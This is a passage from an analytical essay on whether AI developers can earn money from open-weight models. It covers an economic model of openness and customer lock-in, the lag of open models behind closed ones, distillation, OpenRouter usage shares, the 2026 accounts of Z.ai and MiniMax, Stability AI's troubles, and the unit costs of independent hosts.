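The most profitable one depends on k. The table uses one set of the paper's illustrative values: θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness of 1.5. Profit covers both periods.

| Learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Deployer's choice | Incumbent's profit |
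|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Leaves | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Stays | 9.0 |

A developer shares much less of its AI model once it becomes worthwhile to keep the customers who deploy it, then shares more again as those customers learn more from using it. If they learn a great deal, the developer can publish most of what it has and still keep them.

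This is evidence against the claim that openness always destroys a moat. The deployer in the last row stays because of the low fee and the experience it has gained. Dividing the benefit of staying, 1 + kQ₁, by the benefit of switching, 1 + η₁, gives 1 ÷ (1 + η₁) + k × (θ − w₁) ÷ 2c. That ratio falls whenever openness rises, so in the basic version of the model openness always weakens the deployer's attachment. Strong learning doesn't reverse this effect, but it lets the incumbent lose more attachment before the deployer switches.

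The result depends on how much the incumbent's disclosures help a rival. If they made only the incumbent's own AI model easier to adapt, greater openness would increase use and learning without making it easier for the deployer to leave, so it would help the incumbent keep the deployer. In the opposite case, where the deployer's experience carries over to other AI models, an extension of the paper finds that the deployer is harder to keep.

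Xu and colleagues assume that a fully open incumbent always loses the deployer. They consider only values of k low enough to guarantee this, which in the example means below about 0.27. Under a law requiring full openness, the incumbent in the last row would give up on keeping the deployer and charge the high fee, and first-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. They call it an "openness trap" when the harm from a change like this outweighs the later benefit of easier switching.

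Owning the deployer changes the incumbent's incentives, much as Teece's argument would suggest. In another version of the model, the incumbent owns the deployer and requires it to keep using the incumbent's AI model. The incumbent then chooses full openness in both periods because it can no longer lose the customer.

Nobody has measured k for a real product, and the evidence on customer loyalty is indirect. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others still gave one model over 90% of their use. New versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet. Both findings are consistent with deployers becoming attached to a family of models. But Sonnet's weights are closed, and firms may also have stayed because they thought it was better, while Xu and colleagues' model leaves out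 differences in quality.

The paper's economic model also leaves out independent hosts. It assumes that the incumbent alone sets the fee for using its AI model, however open that model is, which rules out the price competition that makes open weights so hard to earn money from. The paper's main example is Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and also sells hosted access to them. A deployer that has spent a year learning to work with Qwen may well want to stay with it, but if the licence allows other companies to host Qwen, the deployer can switch to a cheaper host and still use that experience.

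## Do closed models keep a lead that open ones cannot?

Keeping weights private prevents rivals from hosting a developer's models but not from building competing ones, so the developer's competitive position depends partly on how long its models stay better than those anyone can download. In 2023 an engineer at Google argued that this lead had almost disappeared.

### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, posted the memo inside Google in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). It leaked a month later. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in the newsletter of the research firm SemiAnalysis under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said they disagreed with it.

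Sernau was writing a few weeks after someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant only for researchers. Outsiders had improved it very quickly, often with a technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a far smaller set of numbers to adjust them. A hobbyist could adapt a model this way in an evening for about $100. Vicuna, a LLaMA variant with 13 billion weights, cost $300 to train. Users who compared another variant, Koala, with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

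Sernau predicted from this that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable in quality, and that small models that many people could improve quickly would overtake giant ones. He also predicted that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed course. He called Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its model for free.

Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*, a 2026 retrospective, treats Sernau's memo as a prediction that came true, which is fair on one point. Sernau wrote that Google could not keep its methods secret while its researchers kept leaving for rivals, and open developers have stayed within months of the leaders. Google also followed Sernau's advice to publish small models, releasing its Gemma series.

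The strongest open models are no longer cheap adaptations of small ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training DeepSeek's V4 Pro took nearly half as much computation as training GPT-4. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026.

Sernau's evidence of parity was also weak. Three months after the memo, Meta released Llama 2 70B, a much larger model than Vicuna. In a later comparison on four tests of the period, it scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. The prediction about payment applied only to free models of comparable quality, and none existed in 2023.

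### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They take the best open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first scored as high.

Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in its earlier study of 2023 to October 2025. This comparison is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has been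 rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

Mozilla measured the gap by task length instead. Its data came from METR, a non-profit evaluator that times skilled people on a range of tasks and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's September 2026 estimate, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The task length closed models could handle had been doubling every 5.5 months, so open models were 4.4 months behind (log₂ 1.74 × 5.5). The length for open models had been doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

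Projections of when open models will catch up with closed ones are fragile. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend of one popular index in June and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin warned against believing this, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

On 3 December the gap was in fact 93 days, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models had launched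 with lags of 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, in 2025) and 95 days (Kimi K3), with no obvious trend.

These figures probably understate the gap on hard or unfamiliar work. Developers can tune a model to benchmarks whose questions are public, and Epoch AI suspects that open developers do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 on a set of tests that included two held-out ones, and put it about eight months behind. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

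Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, and none of these methods can include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

### How the gap closes and reopens

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures each with the benchmarks that mattered at the time. At the start of an era, one closed developer finds a new way to make models more useful and pulls ahead. Others then work out what it did. The table shows how long an open model took to match the first closed models of each era. The first duration comes from the two release dates.

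| Era | Early closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning (models that work through a problem before answering) | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (models that carry out long tasks with tools) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
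| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but they have data from just three eras, and the last drop was only about 30% when measured against GPT-5.2. They also measure catch-up to the first model of an era, which its developer soon replaces. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored slightly above Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index, 151.6 to 149.9. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and, four days earlier, Opus 4.7, which scored 156.2.

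One strong release can make an open model seem to have caught up when it hasn't. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building websites and interfaces), and the day after its launch in July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But on Raschka's broader measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work graded by experts, which on the standard Elo scale means winning nearly two-thirds of head-to-head comparisons.

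### What distillation does to a lead

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the experiments, human feedback and failed attempts behind those answers, while the developer pays only for the queries and its own training run. Keeping weights private does not prevent this, because a company can't sell answers without showing them to customers. But distillation transfers what the stronger model can already do, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

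Distillation works. Google distils its small Gemma models from Gemini, and Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

How much leading Chinese models owe to distillation remains in dispute. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's paid interface for distillation, against the terms of service. According to Scott Logic, they never disclosed that evidence. RedMonk described later accusations against Chinese developers as "escalating if unsubstantiated". The accusations still had political effects. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released K3, the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models.

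The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did poorly when British and American government testers asked it to develop software exploits. That would make sense if the models it learned from had refused such requests. But Moonshot may instead have put less work into the skill, and the test results don't show which explanation is right.

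If distillation accounts for much of open models' progress in catching up, closed developers could lengthen their lead by screening customers, limiting access or releasing models later. Those measures would cost them sales and gain little time if open developers mostly rely on published research and their own experiments.

### Who gets used and who gets paid

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that closed models handled about 80% of text tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, at roughly six times the price of open ones. Leading open models typically matched closed ones on benchmarks within months, but many users stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher.

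By mid-2026, a widely repeated claim was that Chinese open-weight models had risen from 4.5% to 63% of business text tokens on OpenRouter. RedMonk repeated it, attributing it to "one report". The two figures are measured differently. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, a Chinese-language article that draws on OpenRouter's data, gives 4.5% as the average for the first half of 2025. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart note from the same site, gives 63% as the peak of a single week.

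| Period | Whose use | Share of text tokens going to Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | US companies | 4.5% |
| Twelve months before February 2026 | US companies | 11% |
| Each week from 8 February 2026 | US companies | Above 30%, with a peak of 46% |
| First week of July 2026 | US companies | 63% |
| Later in July 2026 | US companies | About 58% |
| Week ending 22 November 2026 | All users | 53% |

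The last row uses the weekly totals in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), in which Chinese models account for 111 trillion of 210 trillion text tokens. The rise is therefore real and has lasted, although the usual account compares a low average with a high peak. The figures also count Chinese models rather than open ones. Most of the popular Chinese models have open weights, but Alibaba sells some of its Qwen models only through a paid interface.

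OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or pay for employees' subscriptions. Companies that use it have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one independent host, processes more than 40 trillion text tokens a day, or about 280 trillion a week. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives 250 trillion for its whole platform in the last full week of November.

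Counting text tokens also exaggerates the shift. Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, sent 79% of OpenRouter's text tokens by November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. They reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times, so each finished job uses many tokens and their owners have a strong reason to choose a cheap model.

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold over the same months in which Chinese models grew to more than half of usage on OpenRouter. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. The filing also shows quarter-over-quarter growth slowing from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. At those rates, Anthropic added roughly $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. K3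 came out in the third quarter, but it may have had nothing to do with the slowdown.

Closed developers' prices have both fallen and risen. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, and that November Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of Opus 4.1. Competition among closed developers alone could explain those cuts. By July 2026, 许 wrote, the leading American labs were steadily raising the prices of their flagships, while leading Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less. Developers can evidently still charge more while they hold a lead. But the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Mozilla calculated that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, which is a halving roughly every eight months.

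### Whether the lead is a moat

Closed developers may hold only a temporary lead, with each model earning a premium for a few months until an open one matches it and the developer must pay for the next. Such a lead would fail Buffett's test for a moat. OpenAI's shortfall on GPT-5 is consistent with this interpretation.

How quickly closed models lose their premium depends on what customers need. RedMonk argues that what matters is when open models become "good enough", which it defines as matching the closed models that made AI agents practical in November 2025. It puts that date at April or July 2026, depending on the test. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expects open models to eventually handle 95% of business queries, leaving 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic.

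Even that would leave closed developers with a substantial business. If closed models cost eight times as much per text token, roughly the ratio on Vercel in August, and all queries were the same length, 5% of the queries would bring in about 30% of the spending. Users' needs may also grow. The review of open models in the newsletter Interconnects describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On this view, customers could keep paying for closed models for years even if the lead stays short.

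Customers may instead stay with closed models for reasons other than the models' scores. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, yet SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and the failure of benchmarks to capture real work. GPT-5.2 had likewise outscored Opus 4.5 without giving users a better experience. One firm's preference is weak evidence, but Mozilla's survey of developers supports the same explanation. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. Only 17% of developers complained about model performance, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure and 26% named security or legal compliance. Closed suppliers typically include security certification and promises not to store data. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it has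 no obvious reason to favor closed suppliers.

These advantages come from brand and distribution, and possibly from switching costs, though some customers can leave easily. The start-up Lindy, for example, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. None of these advantages requires secret weights. An open developer could build a good coding product or obtain the same certifications, but it would have to pay for them while other hosts offered the same model at lower prices.

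A moat requires prices that stay above costs as well as revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

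## Can a developer pay for an open model by hosting it?

The most direct way for a developer to earn money from an open model is to sell hosted access to it, competing with any other company that hosts the same weights. Until 2026, outsiders could mostly only guess whether this was profitable. That January, two Chinese developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong, and in August both published accounts for the first half of the year.

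### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai makes the GLM models and sells mainly to businesses and programmers. MiniMax makes models for text, video and sound, and has released the weights of several. It also runs consumer apps such as the video generator Hailuo. The figures below come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Accounting firms reviewed both sets of accounts but did not fully audit them. Z.ai reports in renminbi, and its 2026 revenue was worth about $142 million.

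| First half of the year | Z.ai 2025 (RMB m) | Z.ai 2026 (RMB m) | MiniMax 2025 ($m) | MiniMax 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 190.9 | 953.9 | 30.4 | 116.6 |
| Share from the paid interface and related services | 15.2% | 86.5% | 30.3% | 63.4% |
| Gross profit | 95.4 | 251.6 | 3.7 | 20.8 |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 1,594.7 | 2,131.2 | 124.3 | 296.9 |
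| Reported loss | 2,357.9 | 2,072.0 | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752.0 | 1,964.1 | 138.7 | 293.0 |
| Research ÷ gross profit | 16.7 | 8.5 | 33.7 | 14.3 |

Press accounts disagree about whether the losses grew, because each company gives two figures. Z.ai's reported loss fell by 12.1%, while its adjusted loss rose by 12.1%. Only the reported loss includes a charge for special shares that early investors held. Accounting rules treat such shares as a debt, so the company books a loss when the amount it might owe on them goes up. Z.ai's charge fell from RMB 429 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB 22 million a year later, because the shares became ordinary ones when the company listed. MiniMax's equivalent charge fell from $254 million to $31 million. Neither company paid out cash for these charges, so the adjusted loss is the better guide to the business. It grew at both companies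 and more than doubled at MiniMax.

Research is by far the largest cost. If research spending stayed the same, Z.ai's gross profit would have to be 8.5 times as large to cover it, and MiniMax's 14.3 times. Covering selling and administrative costs as well would take 9.6 and 17.0 times. Both companies roughly halved their research multiples in a year, but the gap between research spending and gross profit widened. Z.ai's gross profit rose by RMB 156 million while its research spending rose by RMB 537 million, and MiniMax's gross profit rose by $17 million while its research spending rose by $173 million.

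### Why margins fell as hosting grew

Z.ai used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, often for government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. Those customers pay for the chips and electricity, and Z.ai pays for the staff who adapt, deliver and maintain the model. When Z.ai hosts the model, it also pays for inference. Its cost of sales rose from RMB 95 million to RMB 702 million in a year, mainly because of computing fees.

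| Z.ai's business | Share of revenue, first half 2025 | Gross margin | Share of revenue, first half 2026 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed on customers' machines | 84.8% | 59.1% | 13.5% | 37.9% |
| Hosted | 15.2% | −0.4% | 86.5% | 24.6% |
| Both | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 26.4% |

If each business had kept its 2025 margin, the shift towards hosting would have cut the overall margin to about 8%. A higher margin on hosting added back about 22 percentage points, and a lower one on installations took away 3. The overall margin fell steadily. Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives a margin of 41.0% for all of 2025, which implies about 38% for the second half.

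Z.ai was still better off, because hosting went from a tiny loss to a gross profit of RMB 203 million, while gross profit from installations halved to RMB 49 million. Z.ai also says its costs for delivering and maintaining installed models are fairly rigid, so they fall little when sales do. A venture fund that needs a very large exit would probably prefer a hosting business with a 25% margin that can grow 28-fold in a year to an installation business with a 59% margin that needs more staff for each new customer.

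The company says its hosting margin improved because it spread fixed costs over more use, raised prices and made inference cheaper. Average interface prices roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, and the inference cost per text token fell by 80%.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a margin of 24.6%. Hosting had a margin of 18.9% in 2025, so its costs were about 81% of revenue. Doubling the price and cutting the cost by four fifths would reduce that share to about 8% and leave a margin above 90%. Timing explains part of the difference, since the 24.6% is an average for January to June and some of the changes came later. The average price may also have risen because customers moved to newer models that cost more to run, and the 80% cut may not apply to every model. If the gains are as broad as the company suggests, Z.ai's accounts for the second half of 2026 should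 show a margin far above 25%.

MiniMax's gross margin rose from 12.1% to 17.9% over the year, which the company credits to more efficient infrastructure. But it almost halved from the previous six months. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79.0 million and gross profit of $20.1 million for the full year, which leaves a margin of 33.7% for the second half after subtracting the first.

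This happened while MiniMax was moving into what had been its more profitable business. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张, 2026) summarised an Epoch AI report on how Chinese developers make money. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's gross margin was 4.7% on consumer apps and 69.4% on its platform for developers and businesses. At those rates, its 2026 mix of sales would have produced an overall margin of about 46%.

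MiniMax has not published the 2026 margin for each business, but the total margin limits what each could be. If the apps' margin was still 4.7%, the platform's was about 25%, almost the same as Z.ai's hosting margin. The platform's margin could have been above 28% only if the apps lost money on each sale. The platform's revenue had grown eightfold in a year, which MiniMax attributes to more paying users, heavier use of the interface and a new subscription called the Token Plan. The new customers seem to have been much less profitable to serve than the old ones.

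### Why customers pay the maker when cheaper hosts exist

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a small, cheap model, on 26 August 2026 and began selling access to it on OpenRouter at a promotional half price. Other hosts were offering it within hours. There were 12 by the next day and 26 by 15 September, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's text tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Use of the model grew by 17% over the period, but Z.ai's daily volume fell by 70%, as 张 reports.

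The same thing happens with larger models. Outside hosts handled about 75% of GLM-5's text tokens on OpenRouter and about 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's in the 24 hours before 16 September, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026).

Z.ai published the Flash weights immediately, giving up the 10-to-14-day head start that RedMonk found typical of Chinese developers. A head start is worth more to a developer that releases new versions often. Z.ai released six versions of its main GLM model in about 11 months, or one every nine or ten weeks. If it held back each version's weights for two weeks, it would be the only seller of its newest model for about a fifth of the year. Customers who want the latest version would have to come to Z.ai first, and some would stay after other companies began hosting it.

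Subscriptions probably retain more customers than head starts do. Z.ai's GLM Coding Plan charges programmers a regular fee for a coding assistant instead of a price per token, so subscribers have little reason to compare hosts every time a cheaper one appears. Use of the plan grew more than 23-fold between the start of 2026 and late August, even though its price rose. Z.ai does not disclose the plan's revenue. The "open platform and API" line in its accounts covers both coding services and API sales, as Osawa notes in *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*.

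The collapse in Z.ai's OpenRouter share did little visible damage, possibly because OpenRouter's figures do not cover subscribers or companies that buy directly from Z.ai. On 16 September, three weeks after the Flash release, Z.ai's managers raised their year-end target for annualised revenue from $2.4 billion to $3 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026).

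Reliability is a weaker reason to choose a model's maker as its host, because the maker may not have enough chips to meet demand. After Z.ai launched GLM-5 in February, demand nearly exhausted its computing power, and it temporarily stopped selling its Coding Plan. DeepSeek's chat service and two of its paid interfaces went down on 7 November. Several large cloud companies have now agreed to host Z.ai's models and share the revenue with it. Moonshot is seeking similar payments through the licence for Kimi K3.

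### DeepSeek and Mistral

Yicai Global reported that DeepSeek's models ranked first and second by use on OpenRouter for five weeks in a row to 22 November 2026. The company's revenue is modest by comparison. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates it at $500 million annualised, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), while Epoch AI estimates about $1 billion. DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai but has not yet published accounts.

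Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of 70% to 80% on its V4 interface, about three times Z.ai's hosting margin. If that is right, a developer can host its own model efficiently enough to earn high margins at low prices. Epoch AI credits the work of DeepSeek's engineers, who are known for reducing the computing power their models need. But an outsider's estimate of a private company's costs is much weaker evidence than reviewed accounts, and no other open developer is known to have a margin close to DeepSeek's estimated one.

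DeepSeek also collects only about 8% of what people spend on its models, by Epoch AI's estimate, though that figure probably does not cover the whole market. If it did, $1 billion of revenue would imply that customers were spending more than $12 billion a year on DeepSeek's models, three times what ByteDance is thought to earn from its entire hosting business. The estimate may be more accurate for OpenRouter, where DeepSeek handled about 30% of the text tokens for V4 Pro. If those tokens brought in only 8% of the spending, DeepSeek's price was about a fifth of what other hosts charged on average.

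Many Western companies that pay five times as much for the same model probably do so because they don't want to send their data to servers in China. A Chinese developer can let these companies use its model by publishing the weights, but it can't easily host the model for them.

The French company Mistral benefits from the desire of many European governments and large companies to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. It sells them hosted access as well as models that they can run on their own machines. The bank HSBC, for example, agreed in December 2025 to run Mistral's commercial models on its own systems. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier.

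Mistral has never relied entirely on open models. It released its first one, Mistral 7B, under the permissive Apache licence in 2023, but a few months later it kept the weights of its first large model private. In 2025 it began selling Mistral Medium 3 as a closed model that business customers could install on their own servers. That December it published its largest model at the time, Mistral Large 3, under the Apache licence. This mix lets Mistral attract customers with open releases and then sell them something that other hosts don't have. Those customers are also paying for a European supplier, an advantage Mistral keeps even when it publishes its weights.

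Mistral's gross margin isn't public, so it is unclear whether the on-site contracts are as profitable as Z.ai's used to be. Z.ai's experience suggests that such work pays well at first but becomes harder to expand.

### Stability AI

Stability AI, a London company founded by Emad Mostaque, nearly collapsed in an earlier attempt to pay for open models by selling hosted access. It helped develop Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, and released the model's weights in August 2022. Two months later the company raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. It sold access to the model through an API and its own website.

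Forbes reported in 2024 that Stability had expected about $11 million in revenue and about $153 million in costs for 2023, including $99 million for rented computing power. The company struggled to pay its cloud suppliers. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left, and Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024. That June, a group of investors including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, put in new money and appointed Prem Akkaraju, former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, to run the company. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt.

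Stability also had a problem that Z.ai doesn't have. Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on a good home computer, so many users didn't need a host. The strongest open language models of 2026 need a cluster of expensive chips, and almost everyone who uses them pays somebody to run them.

Since the rescue, Stability has concentrated on tools for media companies. In July 2024 it changed its licence to require businesses with more than $1 million in yearly revenue to pay for its main models. In 2025 the advertising group WPP invested in it, and it announced partnerships with Electronic Arts, Universal Music and Warner Music. Some researchers who left Stability founded Black Forest Labs, which publishes the weights of its smaller image models but offers the best ones only through a paid interface.

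Z.ai spent 2.2 times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax spent 2.5 times. Both ratios were high, but lower than at Stability, where the computing bill alone was about nine times expected revenue.

### Whether growth can cover the research

The optimistic case rests on revenue growth since June. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $1.0 billion in early July to $1.6 billion in August, according to 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). The August rate equals about $133 million a month, nearly as much as Z.ai earned in the whole first half. MiniMax's managers put its annualised revenue in August above $800 million.

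Z.ai calculated its figure by multiplying its August revenue by 12, while MiniMax multiplied one week's revenue by 52, according to Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). A fast-growing company gets a higher figure from its latest week than from a whole month, and Z.ai's managers said the weekly method would have put theirs above $2 billion.

The table below compares the August figures with research spending. It assumes that gross margins and research spending both stay at their first-half levels.

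| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, August 2026 | $1.6bn | $0.8bn |
| Yearly gross profit at that revenue | $0.42bn | $0.14bn |
| Yearly research spending | $0.63bn | $0.59bn |
| Research ÷ gross profit | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Annualised revenue needed to cover research | $2.4bn | $3.3bn |
| Company's target for the end of 2026 | $3.0bn | $1.0bn |

On these assumptions, Z.ai would cover its research costs before the end of the year if it met its target. MiniMax would still be about $415 million a year short.

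These results depend heavily on the margin. If Z.ai and MiniMax had the 75% margin that Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek, Z.ai would need annualised revenue of about $0.85 billion to cover its research, and MiniMax about $0.8 billion. Both had already reached those levels in August. Whether hosting can pay for an open model therefore depends at least as much on the developer's margin as on sales growth.

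Sceptics doubt that developers can keep much of the revenue from hosting. Beijing Business Today's *透视大模型双雄中报：盈利拐点尚远* (2026) quotes Li Di, the founder of the AI company Nextie, who argues that the move to paid APIs is a return to the way cloud companies rent out servers, with costs that rise in line with sales. Wang Chao, an analyst, says that API revenue depends almost entirely on how capable the model is, which makes the business easy to understand and fiercely competitive.

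The accounts partly support this argument. Z.ai's hosting margin rose from slightly below zero to 24.6% as volume grew, so its hosting costs grew more slowly than its sales. MiniMax's volume also grew, but its overall margin fell by almost half in six months. If Wang is right about capability, each developer also has to keep spending on research just to keep its customers.

Z.ai's chairman, Liu Debing, also expects leads to be brief, but thinks developers will be able to charge more for models that can do tasks no earlier model could, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). Z.ai is trying to sell finished work on this basis. It reports more than RMB 1 billion in orders since August for agents that carry out tasks inside companies, mostly in cybersecurity. These orders are not yet revenue, and the company says in its accounts that its work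 in other fields, such as law and finance, is still at an early stage.

Z.ai's research spending is also likely to rise. If it grew by a third again, as it did in the past year, the company would need annualised revenue of about $3.2 billion to cover it, slightly more than its target. Z.ai has the money for a much larger increase. It raised about RMB 27 billion in a July share sale, almost 13 times its research spending in the first half of the year, and in September it announced plans to raise about $5 billion more, mainly to develop its next model and build computing capacity.

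## Do companies that host other developers' open models have a moat?

Independent hosts such as Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten avoid most of the research spending that burdens Z.ai and MiniMax, and they run open models mostly on rented processors. They lose little when a model is superseded, because they can offer its replacement, often on the day it comes out. But rivals can do the same, so a host's moat has to come from something other than the model.

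### What it costs to produce a text token

A host pays for a processor by the hour, whether or not anyone is using it. Its cost is:

cost per million text tokens = hourly cost ÷ (millions of text tokens per hour at full speed × share of time in use)

Suppose a processor costs $2 an hour and can produce 2 million text tokens in that time. The host charges $1.50 per million.

| | Cost per million, always in use | Margin | Cost per million, in use half the time | Margin |
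|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | $1.00 | 33% | $2.00 | −33% |
| Software that doubles output | $0.50 | 67% | $1.00 | 33% |

To break even, the host has to keep the processor busy two-thirds of the time with ordinary software, but only one-third of the time with the faster software. Good engineers and steady demand are therefore both valuable to a host. A host with many customers whose busy hours differ can keep its processors working when a smaller host's would sit idle.

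This benefit of scale shrinks as a host grows. Raising processor use from 50% to 75% cuts the cost with ordinary software from $2.00 to $1.33 per million tokens, but going from 75% to 90% saves only another $0.22. Helmer's formula for scale economies also depends on a large fixed cost that every competitor must bear. A host's main fixed cost is its engineering team, which is much cheaper than training a leading model, while its processor bill grows with its sales.

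Access to processors may currently be a higher barrier. According to Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud*, Srivastava said that getting Nvidia's B200 chips from a good cloud supplier takes a three-to-five-year contract with 20% to 30% paid in advance. A host that has just raised a billion dollars can sign such a contract, but a small competitor usually can't. In *Why Running an Inference Startup Is So Damn Hard*, eff-kay, a former founder of a small host, calls hosting "a balance-sheet business pretending to be a pure software business". A host that signs still owes the money if its customers leave.

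### How easily rivals catch up

Fireworks has its own serving software, and Together AI claims that its shared service performs about twice as well as the fastest alternative, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026). If that were true for every model, Together would be the only company in the lower row of the table. Most public evidence on speed comes from the companies' own benchmarks and customer stories, as btw.media's *Together AI and the margin test inside the GPU hour* points out.

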